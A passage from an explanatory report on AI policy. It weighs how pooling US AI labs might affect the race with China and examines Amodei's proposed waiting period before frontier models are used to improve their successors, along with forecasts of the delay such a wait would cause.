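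China could also respond by speeding up. If pooling moved the American program forward by six months and China then gained four by merging its own labs, the United States would have only two extra months for a pause. Forethought expects centralizing would probably intensify the race and lead China to try harder to steal the models. A successful theft could end the American lead immediately. Forethought also points out that a project created to beat China would be politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even if it were further ahead than a private lab would have been.

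How China would react is uncertain, because its labs may already be moving as fast as their chips allow. But China would have less reason to hurry if it could verify that the program had paused. That would be difficult if the program was secret, since a data center could look much the same whether or not it had stopped training.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed a way to slow AI development without a merger or a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable." After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to stop AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can understand them.

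Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to the need to balance safety against investors' wish to keep up with rivals. A merged program would escape this kind of pressure, but a law that made every lab wait would also remove much of it.

Two estimates of the effect use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent of each other. Lifland calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence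 by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

After a large jump from pooling, the model already in use might be much further behind the new one. Waiting to use the new model would then delay the program's research more than it would delay a lab that improves its models in small steps. The program's leaders would have a stronger reason to end the wait early, even though testers would most need that time to examine an unfamiliar model. A wait after training also can't prevent harm during the run, so the program would still need to test the model during training.
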